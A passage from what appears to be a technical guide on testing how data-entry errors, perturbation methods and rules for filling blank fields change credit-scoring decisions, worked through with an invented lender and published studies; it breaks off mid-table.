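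None of these three studies counts wrong entries. Blattner and Nelson's "noise" includes everything about a borrower's risk that the score misses, even if every entry in the file is correct, so a tester who made the income errors 2.2 times larger for minority applicants would be misusing the number. Thin files can still make a decision less stable, depending on the model. For example, if a model uses the share of payments made late, one false late payment changes that share by ten percentage points in a file of ten payments but by one point in a file of a hundred.

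A practical approach is to measure errors separately for each group whose error rate might differ. Suppose 60 of the lender's 400 checked applicants are self-employed, and 15 of the 32 wrong incomes are theirs. Their error rate is 25%, against 5% for employees. The 25% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 60 people, and anything from 16% to 37% would be plausible, but the difference is too large to ignore.

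### An error table for the lender

The lender can now write its error model down as a table. Its numbers are invented, like the lender.

| Field | Type of error | Frequency | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, employees | Wrong amount | 5% | Standard deviation of 5%, either direction | 340 records checked against payslips |
| Income, self-employed | Wrong amount | 25% | Standard deviation of 10%, either direction | 60 records checked against bank statements |
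| Debt payments | Loan left out | 6% | 1 to 10 points too low | Comparison with credit agency's file |
| Debt payments | Blank | 4% | Whole value missing | System log |
| Months in job | Wrong month | 5% | 1 or 2 months, either direction | 400 records checked against employers' letters |
| Months in job | Wrong year | 2% | 12 months, either direction | 400 records checked against employers' letters |
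| Late payments | Another person's late payment | Unknown, test 0.5% to 10% | 1 too many | None of its own; FTC study as a rough guide |
| Late payments | No report arrived, zero entered | 3% | Unknown, test 1 to 3 too few | System log |

The approved applicant is an employee, and only 5% of employees' recorded incomes are wrong. An income error would flip the approval 25% of the time, so the chance of a flip from this source is 25% × 5%, or 1.25%. For a self-employed applicant with an identical record, the chance is 25% × 37%, or about 9%. The lender's formula treats the two applicants alike, so the difference comes entirely from how often their recorded incomes are wrong.

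Errors that go mostly in one direction need more care. If a clerk left one of the applicant's loans off the form, the recorded debts would fall and the approval would stand. But the €500 in the record may already be missing a loan, and adding 1.1 points to the debt field would be enough for a refusal. The tester has to decide whether to simulate a new error in a correct record or the correction of an existing error, and should report which one they chose.

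### Testing a range when there is no evidence

A late payment wrongly copied from another person's record would always flip this approval, so the chance of a flip from this error equals how often the error occurs. That could be 0.5% or 10% of the time. This error, which the lender knows least about, may therefore matter more than all the income errors the lender measured.

When there is no evidence of how often an error occurs or how large it is, the tester should test a range of values and report the result for each. The range should be wide enough to include values most people would consider too low or too high, and the tester should choose it before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to report only the values that make the model look good or bad.

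If the lender had never checked any incomes, its results for the approved applicant would look like this:

| Standard deviation of income errors | Chance that an error flips the approval |
|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 43% |

The curve is steepest between 1% and 5%, so checking some payslips would help show where in that range the real errors lie. The difference between 10% and 20% hardly matters for this applicant, because the approval is unreliable at either error size.

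## Generating the perturbed records

The tester now has to put the errors listed in the lender's error table into copies of real records. The simplest method is to add random noise to every field, but this gives some copies impossible values, such as 0.3 of a late payment, or contradictory ones, such as a lower income with an unchanged debt-to-income ratio. The procedure that Prakash and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo avoids many of these problems and is a good starting point, although it imitates small differences between similar people better than it imitates a clerk's mistakes.

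### Adding noise to numeric fields

In each copy of a record, Prakash and colleagues change every numeric field by

change in field j = ε_j × b × σ_j

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of field j across all records, b is the budget, and ε_j is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 2%, 99.7% of the changes are smaller than 6% of the field's standard deviation.

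The budget is a percentage of the spread between people, whereas the lender's error table gives income errors as a percentage of each person's income. Suppose incomes among the lender's applicants have a standard deviation of €1,000. A 5% budget then produces noise with a standard deviation of €50 for everyone, whether they earn €1,200 or €6,000, but a 5% error in the approved applicant's income is €125. Two testers could both report a "5% perturbation" when one had added two and a half times as much noise to this applicant's income as the other.

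The draws for different fields can be independent or correlated. To correlate them, the tester measures how the fields vary together across all records, then gives the draws the same correlations. One customer in the Taiwanese credit card data had bills of 19,549 and 19,920 New Taiwan dollars in two neighbouring months. Customers with a high bill in one month usually have a high bill in the next, so correlated noise tended to move both bills in the same direction. Independent noise often raised one and lowered the other.

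Prakash and colleagues also describe an adaptive version, which adds less noise where records are close together. They divide each field's values into bins containing equal numbers of people and measure the standard deviation within each bin, smoothed across neighbouring bins. If s is the result for the person's bin, σ_j becomes

adapted σ_j = σ_j × s / (the largest s or σ_j, whichever is smaller)

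Suppose that s is €60 among applicants who earn about €2,500 and €1,500 among the highest earners. The adapted σ takes the same values, so a 5% budget gives noise of €3 for the approved applicant, whose approval would practically never flip, and €75 for a high earner. Adaptive noise makes sense for checking that a model treats similar people similarly, but how accurately a clerk types an income doesn't depend on how many other applicants earn about the same. If used to test for record errors, adaptive noise could make crowded parts of the data look much safer than they are.

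Whole-number fields need rounding after the noise is added, and rounding removes any change smaller than one half. If late payments have a standard deviation of 0.8 across applicants, a 5% budget gives noise of 0.04, and practically no copy would gain a late payment. The test would then miss an error that always flips this approval. Prakash and colleagues solve this by increasing the noise for such fields. For a count like late payments, adding one late payment to a chosen share of the copies is simpler and also makes the error rate explicit.

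Skewed fields cause a different problem, because a few very large values inflate the standard deviation. The *Robustness* documentation for PiML, a toolbox that tests machine learning models, describes adding noise to ranks as an alternative. The program sorts the values, moves a record up or down the ranking at random and uses the value at the new position. The new value comes from a real record, but it can be far from the original. In the documentation's example, the ten values are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50, and a move of one rank can turn a 3 into a 40.

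### Changing categories

A categorical field such as marital status has no standard deviation, and its values have no natural order. PiML picks a share of the records at random and redraws their categories in proportion to how common each category is in the data. With three categories that make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data, and a perturbation size of 0.3, the program redraws the category in 30% of the records. Many of these get their old category back, so only about 20% of all records change. The testing tool H2O Model Validation uses the same method by default, according to its documentation page *settings robustness*. A tester who wants 30% of the categories to be wrong has to exclude the original category from the draw.

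Prakash and colleagues object that random redrawing ignores how different two categories are and can produce combinations that make no sense. They measure the distance between two categories by the difference in their default rates, then rescale each field so that its two most different categories are 1 apart. To perturb a record, they add up the distances across the category fields and choose at random among combinations that occur in the training data and are close enough to the original. The tester can also keep the original categories in a set share of the copies, because otherwise a field with only two values might change every time.

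The rescaling has odd effects in the Taiwanese data. Default rates differ by 3.8 percentage points between customers with graduate degrees and those with university degrees, but by only 2.3 points between single and married customers. Yet the change in education counts as a distance of 0.21 and the change in marital status as 0.97. Education has an "others" category with a very low default rate, which shrinks the rescaled distances between its main categories. The study's category budget of 0.2 allows a total distance of 0.6 across sex, education and marital status, so by this arithmetic no copy at that budget could switch between single and married, or from one sex to the other.

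Choosing categories with similar default rates also tends to keep the score changes small. That suits a test of local smoothness, but a clerk who clicks the wrong line in a menu may pick a category with a very different default rate. To simulate such mistakes, the tester should use the rates at which staff confuse one category with another, if an audit has measured them.

Some category changes should affect other fields too. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attack research, gives the example of changing a person's status from employed to unemployed. This is one small edit by a simple count, but it alters the whole case. If the lender had such a field, a copy marked "unemployed" with €2,500 in wages and 24 months in the current job would represent a data entry mistake, not a person who had lost their job.

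### The Taiwanese credit card study

Prakash and colleagues used this procedure to compare their three models on the Taiwanese data. The numeric fields include the credit limit, age, and the bills, payments and repayment status from April to September 2005. They made 100 copies of each test record, with a budget of 5% for numeric fields and 0.2 for categories.

Each customer's volatility is the square root of the average squared difference between the original prediction and the predictions for the 100 copies. The overall volatility is the average across all customers. The volatility figures below come from changes to the numeric fields.

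| | Linear model | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, correlated noise | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| Volatility, independent noise | 0.378 | 0.426 | 0.456 |
| Volatility, correlated adaptive noise | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Volatility, independent adaptive noise | 0.107 | 0.139 | 0.152 |

Prakash and colleagues do not say what scale the volatility figures are on. They call the predictions probabilities, but they also say the measure has no upper limit, and differences between probabilities cannot exceed 1. A typical change of 42 percentage points would also be implausible for a linear model under such small noise. The figures are more likely to be in log-odds, the scale of z in the lender's formula. For a customer with a 22% risk of default, a change of 0.422 in log-odds would move the risk to about 30% or 16%, which is still a large change for a lender with a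 threshold at 20%.

The models rank in the same order in all four rows, but the size of the changes depends heavily on the kind of noise. Adaptive noise cut volatility by about two thirds or more compared with non-adaptive noise. Correlated noise produced 12% to 17% more volatility than independent noise in the non-adaptive version, and 5% to 10% more in the adaptive one.

Prakash and colleagues attribute the effect of correlation to groups of similar fields in the data, such as the six monthly bills. A model can spread its weight over all six, so if the bills rise together, their effects on the score add up, whereas independent changes partly cancel out. With six bills of equal weight and equal noise, moving them all together would shift the score about 2.4 times as much as moving them independently. The measured difference is far smaller, presumably because the bills are only part of the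 record and the models do not weight them equally. But if two fields usually rise together and have weights of opposite sign, correlated noise makes the score change less than independent noise does.

The network was steadier than the trees when only numeric fields changed, but it was the least steady of the three models when categories changed too. It relied more on sex, education and marital status than the other two did, so changes to those fields affected its predictions more. When Prakash and colleagues then raised both budgets together, keeping the category budget five times the numeric one, the trees became steadier than the linear model. A different ratio might have produced a different ranking, so a report of such a comparison should state the budget for each kind of field.

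### When one field depends on another

The lender's debt field is a ratio, monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. If a clerk enters too low an income, the ratio comes out too high, and both mistakes raise the applicant's estimated risk. With income written as y, in hundreds of euros, and debt payments fixed at €500, the formula becomes

z = −1.02 − 0.04y + 15/y

The −1.02 combines the constant with the 24 months in the job, and 15/y is the weight of 0.03 multiplied by the ratio. The lender refuses the loan once z reaches −1.386, when y is 24.48. So a fall of about €52 turns the approval into a refusal, compared with €84 if the ratio stays at 20%. Roughly 60% of the rise in z comes from the lower income itself and the rest from the higher ratio.

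An error with a standard deviation of 5%, or €125, now flips the approval 34% of the time instead of 25%. After accounting for how rarely employees' recorded incomes are wrong, the applicant's overall chance of a flip from an income error rises from 1.25% to 1.7%. For a self-employed applicant with an identical record, it rises from about 9% to about 10%.

Adding separate noise to each field would not give the right answer. A 5% error in income changes z by about 0.05 directly and by about 0.03 through the ratio. The combined standard deviation depends on how the two changes are linked:

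| How the tester changes the fields | Standard deviation of the change in z | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.05 | 25% |
| Income and ratio, independently | √(0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.058 | 28% |
| Income, with the ratio recomputed | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | 34% |

Correlated noise does not solve this problem either, because it copies the correlation between fields across different people. If the lender's applicants who earn more also borrow more, income and the debt ratio could be almost uncorrelated, and correlated noise would then change them nearly independently. But if the system computes the ratio from income, a wrong income always produces a wrong ratio in the same record.

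Prakash and colleagues consider it acceptable to ignore correlations when the budget is low, because the perturbed data still look much like the original. This is reasonable for loose statistical associations, but it fails even at very low budgets when one field is computed from another. In the lender's formula, the ratio increases the effect of an income error by about 60%, whether the error is €5 or €50.

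### Errors before and after the system computes the ratio

The remedy is to change the entries on the application form and run the lender's own code again, so that it recomputes every field that depends on them. But this is only correct for errors that enter at the form. A program might also corrupt the income later, when it copies the finished record into the scoring system, and the ratio would then still be right. The same €60 error has different results in the two cases:

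| Where the error enters | Income | Debt ratio | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | €2,500 | 20.0% | −1.420 | Approve |
| On the form | €2,440 | 20.5% | −1.381 | Refuse |
| After the ratio is ready | €2,440 | 20.0% | −1.396 | Approve |

Working with the original entries also shows how sensitive the decision is to errors in the debt field. The approval flips if the ratio rises by 1.1 points, which for this applicant means an extra €28 a month in debt payments. An error in the income field would have to be larger in euros to change the decision.

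Months in the job is also computed from the start date. Suppose the applicant started on 11 April, wrote the date as 11/4 and applied at the end of April two years later. If the lender's system reads the date in the American order, it takes the start date as 4 November and calculates 17 months in the job instead of 24, a difference just large enough to cause a refusal. Adding random noise of one or two months to the computed field would never produce this error.

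The test should also include faults in the code. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a model whose training data and live data passed through separate versions of the preparation code. The versions gradually diverged, which introduced errors that were hard to detect. To imitate a fault like this, or the one at Equifax, the tester has to leave the form entries unchanged and alter how the code processes them.

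### Impossible records

General-purpose methods generate many test records that could not exist, which can distort the results. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 records to test boosted trees that detect intrusions into computer networks. They ran several attacks, which are programs that search for changes to a record that alter the prediction. One attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it treated the state of each network connection as a set of ordinary numbers. The altered records contained values as high as 247,739, whereas a valid record has a 1 for the actual state and a 0 for every other state.

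When Silva and colleagues discounted changes that came from invalid or very distant records, the share of predictions changed by the attack fell from 81.8% to 0.12%. A version of the attack that turned its output back into valid records changed 42.9%. The first figure was therefore far too high, and the discounted one was far too low because it came from an unsuitable attack. Another method, designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the predictions with records that needed no discount, so respecting the format did not always make an attack weaker.

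The discount can make a fragile model look safe. Silva and colleagues combine their results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. In the worst case, the model scored 13 against methods suited to tables and 73 against the unconstrained ones. They warn that a user could mistake the score of 73 for evidence that the model is robust. Their validity checks cover whole numbers and categories but not dependencies between fields, which they leave to future work. The checks would therefore accept a lender's record in which the debt ratio contradicts the income.

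When testing for record errors, though, the tester should keep some impossible records, because real files contain them. Schelter and colleagues describe a case from practice in which an engineer who did not know how the model worked wrote code that replaced missing ages with zero. The model then treated these adults as toddlers. A test that allowed only plausible ages would have missed the fault.

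Whether a perturbed copy belongs in the flip rate depends on whether the organisation's system would accept it. If the lender's software refuses a negative number of late payments, the tester can leave such copies out. If it accepts an income of €250,000 a month, the copy should stay in. The tester should therefore be careful with the Wells Fargo option of pulling extreme values back to the lowest or highest value in the data, because it would hide the effect of a misplaced decimal point. Some systems catch a bad record but then treat it as a refusal. *TabularBench* describes a design in which the system quarantines an input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection. Rejection by a data check affects an applicant much as rejection by the score does, so the tester should count these cases separately instead of dropping them.

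Research on attacks usually excludes fields that a person cannot alter, such as age. A test of record errors should still include date of birth, because a clerk can mistype it. H2O's tool does not let users perturb date and time columns, so to simulate the wrong start date, a tester would have to change the number of months directly or prepare the altered records elsewhere.

### Tools that put errors into records

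Schelter and colleagues built Jenga, an open-source library, to test how data errors affect a model's predictions. The user chooses a field, a type of error and the share of records to corrupt. Jenga changes the original data before it reaches the model, so computed fields also change if the supplied model includes the steps that compute them. Jenga can add random noise, remove values or swap the contents of two fields, as happens when someone fills in the wrong boxes. It can also multiply values by 10, 100 or 1,000, as happens when a program records milliseconds instead of seconds.

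Jenga can choose which records to corrupt completely at random, according to another field, or according to the value it will corrupt. These options match the three missingness mechanisms, but they apply to every type of error. For example, the lender could choose records by employment status, putting income errors into 25% of self-employed applicants' records and 5% of employees'.

The tester should check the default settings against the error table. Multiplying an income by ten makes an applicant look safer, so that error could never turn an approval into a refusal. The tester also has to divide some incomes, or enter a weekly wage as if it were monthly. Entering the approved applicant's weekly wage of €577 as monthly income would raise the debt ratio to 87% and the estimated probability of default to 0.79. Jenga's standard evaluation reports how well the model predicts outcomes on the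 corrupted data, so a tester who wants to find changed decisions has to save the decisions and compare them record by record.

A second evaluation in Jenga checks whether a set of validation rules would have caught the harmful errors. This helps a lender decide which impossible records to keep in the test, and it may reveal a simple fix. For example, a rule that flags any debt ratio above 80% would stop the weekly wage before it reached the model.

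*CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer library, tab_err, whose developers include one of Jenga's authors. The library lets users set separately what an error does to a value, which records it affects and how often it occurs. Its documentation lists wrong units, fixed amounts added to a number, swapped categories and typing errors based on neighbouring keys. Another option rearranges the parts of a value such as a date, which could turn 11 April into 4 November.

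Errors can also occur together. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a graph records which fields make errors in other fields more likely. For example, a wage might be missing more often when a patient has no insurance. The user can add plausibility rules to exclude unrealistic patterns. Zhu and colleagues criticise Jenga and similar tools for using overly simple errors, and found that structured errors in about 5% of the data did far more damage than random ones. But they searched for the most harmful patterns, and their errors could affect the training data as well as the records being scored, so the result does not show how often ordinary mistakes would change a finished model's decisions.

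A model can also learn to generate errors from examples. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) presents TableEG, a language model fine-tuned to produce errors that resemble those in real tables. This could help where an organisation cannot easily describe its errors as rules. A lender would still have to compare the generated errors with those found in its own audit, since mistakes in other organisations' tables may be quite different from those on its loan forms.

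### Copies of the approved applicant's record

For the invented lender, a short script is enough. For each copy, it starts from the original form entries, makes one of the errors in the table, applies the lender's validation rules, recomputes the debt ratio and the months in the job, and scores the result. Some of the copies might look like this:

| Error in the copy | Income | Debt ratio | Months in job | Late payments | Probability of default | Decision |
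|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,500 | 20.0% | 24 | 0 | 0.195 | Approve |
| Income €90 too low | €2,410 | 20.7% | 24 | 0 | 0.204 | Refuse |
| Income €140 too high | €2,640 | 18.9% | 24 | 0 | 0.181 | Approve |
| Loan of €100 a month left out | €2,500 | 16.0% | 24 | 0 | 0.177 | Approve |
| Start date two months too late | €2,500 | 20.0% | 22 | 0 | 0.196 | Approve |
| Start date one year too late | €2,500 | 20.0% | 12 | 0 | 0.204 | Refuse |
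| Another person's late payment | €2,500 | 20.0% | 24 | 1 | 0.285 | Refuse |

The script could instead draw errors at the rates in the error table, which would show what happens when two errors occur in the same record, but most copies would be identical to the original. If income errors, omitted loans, wrong months and wrong years occur independently, about 83 of 100 copies would contain none of them. Only about five would have a wrong income, too few to estimate how often such an error flips the decision. A more efficient method is to make at least 100 copies with a wrong income, find the share whose decision flips, and multiply that share by 5%, the proportion of employees' records with such an error. The tester can do the same for each of the other errors, then check combinations of errors in a separate run at the rates in the table.

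## Testing with missing fields

Suppose the approved applicant leaves out the number of months they have worked in their current job. If the lender's software fills in zero, the estimated probability of default rises from 0.195 to 0.214 and the lender refuses the loan. If it fills in 36, the median among the lender's applicants, the probability falls to 0.185 and the lender approves the loan. A test with missing fields therefore measures both the model and the rule for filling blanks.

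### What software puts in a blank

The simplest rule for filling a blank inserts a fixed value, often zero. Another inserts the mean or median of the field in past records. An imputation model predicts the missing value from the fields that are present. Developers can also add a "was missing" field, which is 1 if the value was blank and 0 otherwise, and which gets its own weight. Decision trees can handle a blank without filling it, by sending records with that field missing down one branch at each split that uses it.

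The table applies these rules to the applicant, with an invented mean, prediction and "was missing" weight.

| Rule for a blank job field | Months used | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blank (true value) | 24 | 0.195 | Approve |
| Zero | 0 | 0.214 | Refuse |
| Median | 36 | 0.185 | Approve |
| Mean | 58 | 0.169 | Approve |
| Predicted from other fields | 15 | 0.202 | Refuse |
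| Median, plus a "was missing" field with weight +0.1 | 36 | 0.201 | Refuse |

Values of 18 months or more lead to approval, and lower values to refusal. In a linear formula, the "was missing" field shifts the inserted value. Adding 0.1 to z is equivalent to subtracting 20 months, so the last rule treats the applicant as if they had been in the job for 16 months.

Zero is the worst possible value for time in a job but the best for debts. If the debt field is blank instead, inserting zero gives a probability of 0.117 and an approval, while inserting a median of 25% gives 0.219 and a refusal.

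A generous rule can also reward people for leaving fields blank. Someone with the same income and debts who started their job three months ago would score 0.212 and be turned down. If they left the length of employment blank and the lender filled in the median, they would get the loan.

Some imputation methods draw values at random, so the same incomplete record can get different scores each time it is processed. In an example from Arif Khan and colleagues, someone applies twice for the same job, and the software estimates their missing salary very differently each time. A tester should score an incomplete record several times before attributing a changed decision to the missing field.

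### When a field was never blank in training

Developers often delete incomplete rows before they fit a model, as Maurino did with the loan data. A live application may then be the first record with a missing field that the model processes, and how the model handles it depends on the software library.

Most tree libraries can learn how to handle blanks, but only if the training data contain some. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) recommends a method that tries three options at each split: blanks go left, blanks go right, or blanks go one way and all known values the other. It keeps whichever option predicts best. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, uses this method, and so does the histogram-based boosting in scikit-learn, a general machine learning library.

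As a fallback, boosted trees in H2O, another machine learning platform, send a record with a missing value down the branch that most training records took, according to H2O's documentation page *Missing Values*. scikit-learn's boosted trees use the same fallback.

LightGBM, an alternative to XGBoost, converts the blank to zero, as one of its developers explained in reply to AlbertoEAF (2020). A year later another user, rmminusrslash, pointed out in *missing values during prediction should throw an Exception* that the library does this without warning. A bug could wipe out several fields, or all of them, and the model would still return a prediction. The maintainers closed the request and moved it to their general list of wanted features.

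XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that trees learn during training which branch to take when a value is missing, but it doesn't cover fields that had no missing values in the training data. For those fields, a tester has to blank the value in a few records and see what the model does.

These fallbacks can produce opposite decisions from the same tree. The lender's alternative model from earlier first splits applicants by whether they have been in the job for at least 24 months. Since the median is 36 months, most training records took the branch for 24 months or more.

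| Software | Number that is blank for the first time | Applicant's result from the lender's tree |
|---|---|---|
| H2O boosted trees | Follows the majority branch | 0.14, approve |
| scikit-learn boosted trees | Follows the majority branch | 0.14, approve |
| LightGBM | Becomes zero | 0.26, refuse |
| XGBoost trees | No rule in the FAQ | Needs a trial run |

Linear models also differ in how they handle blanks. H2O's generalised linear model and the one in its Driverless AI product both insert the mean by default, according to *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*. XGBoost's linear option inserts zero, while scikit-learn's logistic regression stops with an error, which at least alerts someone to the blank. CatBoost, another tree library, ranks a blank below every real value by default but has a setting that treats blanks as errors.

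According to its *Advanced Topics* page, LightGBM also treats a category that wasn't in the training data as missing. If the lender adds "platform worker" to its list of job types after training, the model can treat that field as blank even though the applicant filled it in.

The storage format can also matter. Sparse tables save space, usually by leaving out zeros, and XGBoost's trees treat the omitted entries as missing. In an ordinary table, the same entries are real zeros. The applicant's zero late payments could therefore count as a known good record in an ordinary table but as a blank in a sparse one. A tester should use the same format as the live system.

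### When inserting a constant does no harm

Statisticians have long warned against filling blanks with the mean, because it distorts the relationships between fields. Josse and colleagues showed that the practice can still be harmless if the only goal is prediction, because the model's predictions can be as good as any that the visible data allow. The proof assumes unlimited training data, a learning method flexible enough to fit any pattern, and the same fill-in value in training and in use. It also assumes that, once the other fields are known, the fact that a field is blank carries no information about the missing value or the outcome.

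Filling a missing field with a constant works because the model can treat the constant as a code for "blank" and learn the outcomes of people with the same blank and similar values in their other fields. The constant does not have to be a good guess of the missing value.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, extended the result to other filling rules and to blanks that do carry information. With unlimited data, the prediction for a record that contains the inserted value is

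prediction = α × (average outcome if blank) + (1 − α) × (average outcome if the value is real)

Among people whose other fields are the same, α is the share of such records in which the value was originally blank. The prediction for people with blanks is the best possible only if α is 1.

Suppose that 4% of otherwise similar borrowers have a blank job field and 2% have really been in their jobs for 36 months. If the lender fills the blanks with 36, then α, the share of 36s that were filled in, is 4/6, or two thirds. If 28% of the borrowers with blanks and 10% of those with a real 36 default, the model predicts a 22% default rate for everyone with a 36 in the field. The lender then refuses people who really have been in their jobs for 36 months, even though their records are complete.

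So it is best to insert a conspicuous value, and a plausible one can do harm. A value such as 999 months would make α equal to 1, and a tree could easily split those records off. But the lender's linear formula would treat it as 83 years in the job and estimate the probability of default at 0.002.

Filling in a missing number with the mean is usually safe when the field is measured finely enough that hardly anyone has exactly that value. For categories, Bertsimas and colleagues recommend adding a category called "missing" instead of inserting the most common one. On up to 41 datasets with artificially generated outcomes, inserting the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They found no significant effect on real outcomes, so the choice may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. For numbers, predicting each missing field from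 the others was not significantly different from using the mean in average accuracy in five of seven comparisons and was slightly worse in two.

The rule for filling blanks has to be the same in training and in use because the inserted constant is a code for a missing value. If the lender trained its model with 36 and now inserts this month's median of 30, the model may not process the blank as missing. Josse and colleagues note that estimating the inserted values separately from new data fails completely when there is only one new record, as is usual when someone applies for a loan.

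A model trained only on complete records never learns the code that marks a blank. In the paper's example, a field is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is on average the square of the field. Filling a blank with the mean of ½ gives a prediction of ¼, but the average outcome for people with a blank is ⅓, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average.

The lender's logistic regression is not flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a field that is blank whenever its value is very high. For a linear model, the right constant to fill in is the average of those high values, which is well above the average of the known ones. A more flexible model could make up for the wrong constant, but it needed far more training records.

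### Why a correct average does not protect one applicant

Even if every condition holds, the theorem is about averages. Suppose the lender has correctly learned that 21% of people with a blank job field and otherwise the same record as the applicant default. Applying its threshold to this prediction, the best available, the lender refuses them all. The applicant is refused too, although their complete record gives a predicted default risk of 19.5% and would have qualified them for the loan.

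Multiple imputation makes this uncertainty visible. The lender draws several plausible values for the blank, scores the record with each and averages the results. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best prediction if the model is right for complete records and the blanks are missing at random. Suppose the draws for the applicant are 2, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 120 months. The average probability is 0.188, which means approval, but the three lowest values would each have led to a refusal. A tester should keep the separate decisions as well as the average. (Checking every possible value, and not just a sample, requires the methods of the next section.)

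### Deleting fields on purpose

In the basic test, the tester scores a complete record, deletes a field, lets the organisation's own software handle the blank, and scores the record again. The tester should delete the field as early in the process as possible, because other values may be calculated from it. If the applicant's income is deleted from the form, the lender cannot compute the debt ratio either, and software that inserts zero for the income would divide by zero when calculating that ratio.

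Deleting fields one at a time is not enough, because the effects can cancel out or add up. This is what happens to the applicant when the job field, the debt field or both are blank:

| Blank fields | Zeros inserted | Medians inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Months in job | 0.214, refuse | 0.185, approve |
| Debt payments | 0.117, approve | 0.219, refuse |
| Both | 0.130, approve | 0.209, refuse |

When blank fields are filled with zeros, the applicant is worse off with one blank than with two. Finding effects like this requires blanking fields in pairs as well as one at a time. A model with 30 fields has 435 pairs, so the tester should start with fields that tend to be missing together, such as those on the same page of the form or from the same credit agency.

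The tester then repeats the test under each missingness mechanism. To imitate a system fault, they could delete the job field from 10% of records at random. To make blanks depend on a visible field, they could delete it from the records of 20% of self-employed applicants and 5% of employees. To make blanks depend on the missing value itself, they could delete it from the records of 30% of people with less than a year in the job and 5% of everyone else.

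The mechanism that causes missing fields may also differ between training and use. Suppose that, in the lender's past data, most blanks came from people who had just lost their jobs, so the model learned a weight of +0.3 for the "was missing" field. If an outage then erases the job field from every application, the software inserts 36 months for the approved applicant, adds 0.3 to z and arrives at 0.235. The lender now refuses the loan, even though the blank no longer suggests a lost job. To check for this problem, the tester trains a model under one mechanism, tests it on records with fields deleted under another, and repeats this for every combination of mechanisms.

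To compare filling rules, the tester needs a version of the model trained with each rule. The tester should judge the rules by the decisions they change, because a more accurate guess can change a decision that a less accurate one would not. For the applicant, the predicted value of 15 months is closer to the true 24 than the median of 36 is, but only the predicted value changes the decision.

Testers should count flips separately by direction, because two rules for filling in a missing field could produce the same number of flips with very different consequences. In the lender's formula, inserting zero months can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, because nobody has been in a job for less than zero months. Inserting the median helps people with short job histories and hurts those with long ones.

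Counts of changed decisions by group should also account for how often each group has blanks. Suppose deleting the job field reverses 20% of approvals among both employees and the self-employed. If 3% of employees and 12% of the self-employed leave it blank in practice, the blanks reverse 0.6% of approvals among employees and 2.4% among the self-employed.

These tests rely on people with complete records, who may differ from people who leave fields blank. The lender can check by contacting a random sample of applicants who left fields blank, asking for the missing values, and comparing the decisions with and without them.

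### The Shades-of-Null experiments

The largest comparison of filling methods for decisions of this kind is Shades-of-Null, a test suite that Arif Khan and colleagues built. They started with seven complete datasets, which ranged from 952 diabetes records to 302,640 employment records and included 1,000 German credit records. They deleted values, applied 15 ways of handling the gaps and trained six types of model, in 29,736 runs.

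They tried to make the deletions socially realistic. In the diabetes data, for example, one version removed the answer about family history from 25% of people with diabetes in the family and 5% of those without. In the main experiments, 30% of the training and test data had gaps. Some runs mixed all three mechanisms, and others changed the mechanism or the amount of missing data between training and testing.

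No method of handling missing values was best everywhere. Deleting incomplete rows did worst overall, and on the small diabetes dataset it lowered the F1 score by up to 0.1. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms.) Filling gaps with the median or the most common category was often competitive with far more complex methods. More accurate guesses of the missing values did not reliably lead to a better model. One simple method guessed almost none of the missing categories in the diabetes data correctly, yet the model trained with it had about the same F1 as models trained with nearly perfect guesses.

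To measure stability, Arif Khan and colleagues trained each model 50 times on random samples containing 80% of the training data. For each person, they computed

label stability = |positive decisions − negative decisions| / 50

If 45 of the 50 models approve someone and five refuse, the label stability is 0.8. Even simple methods of filling in missing values kept stability close to that of models trained on complete data when the dataset was large, but only a few methods did so on small datasets. Logistic regression tended to be more stable and single decision trees less so.

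They also found that the amount of missing data at the time of use had little effect on label stability, which measures how consistent a decision is when the model is retrained. A blank can change decisions without lowering label stability. If all 50 models approve a complete record and all 50 refuse the same record with a blank, label stability is 1 both times, although the blank has flipped every decision. A lender therefore still needs the deletion test.

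The fairness results are more worrying. Arif Khan and colleagues compared how often members of different groups received a favourable decision when they should have. When the blanks followed the same pattern in training and in use, most methods kept the difference between groups about the same as for a model trained on complete data. When the pattern changed, fairness improved or worsened with no consistent trend. For example, with values missing completely at random in the diabetes training data, the missForest method preserved fairness when 30% of both the training and test data had gaps, but worsened it when the training share was 10% or 50%. When the training gaps depended on visible fields, these results were reversed. Some of this may be chance, since the dataset has only 952 people. Still, a lender that checks fairness only before launch cannot assume that the result will hold once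 the pattern of blanks changes.

Arif Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Zhang and Long also found that fairness could change with the mechanism that made values missing, even when the method of filling them in stayed the same. Zhang and Long used only one dataset, on reoffending, and generated its blanks at random.

Shades-of-Null uses artificial blanks because the researchers needed to know the true values. They suggest that real data, which already contain unknown errors, could produce larger losses than they measured.

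### Better results after training on damaged data

In Maurino's credit study, several models trained on damaged loan data and tested on clean data did better than models trained on clean data, which seems to contradict all this. The table shows F1 scores for identifying defaulters, averaged over runs that each had missing values in a different field.

| Model | Clean training data | 30% of a field missing | 50% of a field missing |
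|---|---|---|---|
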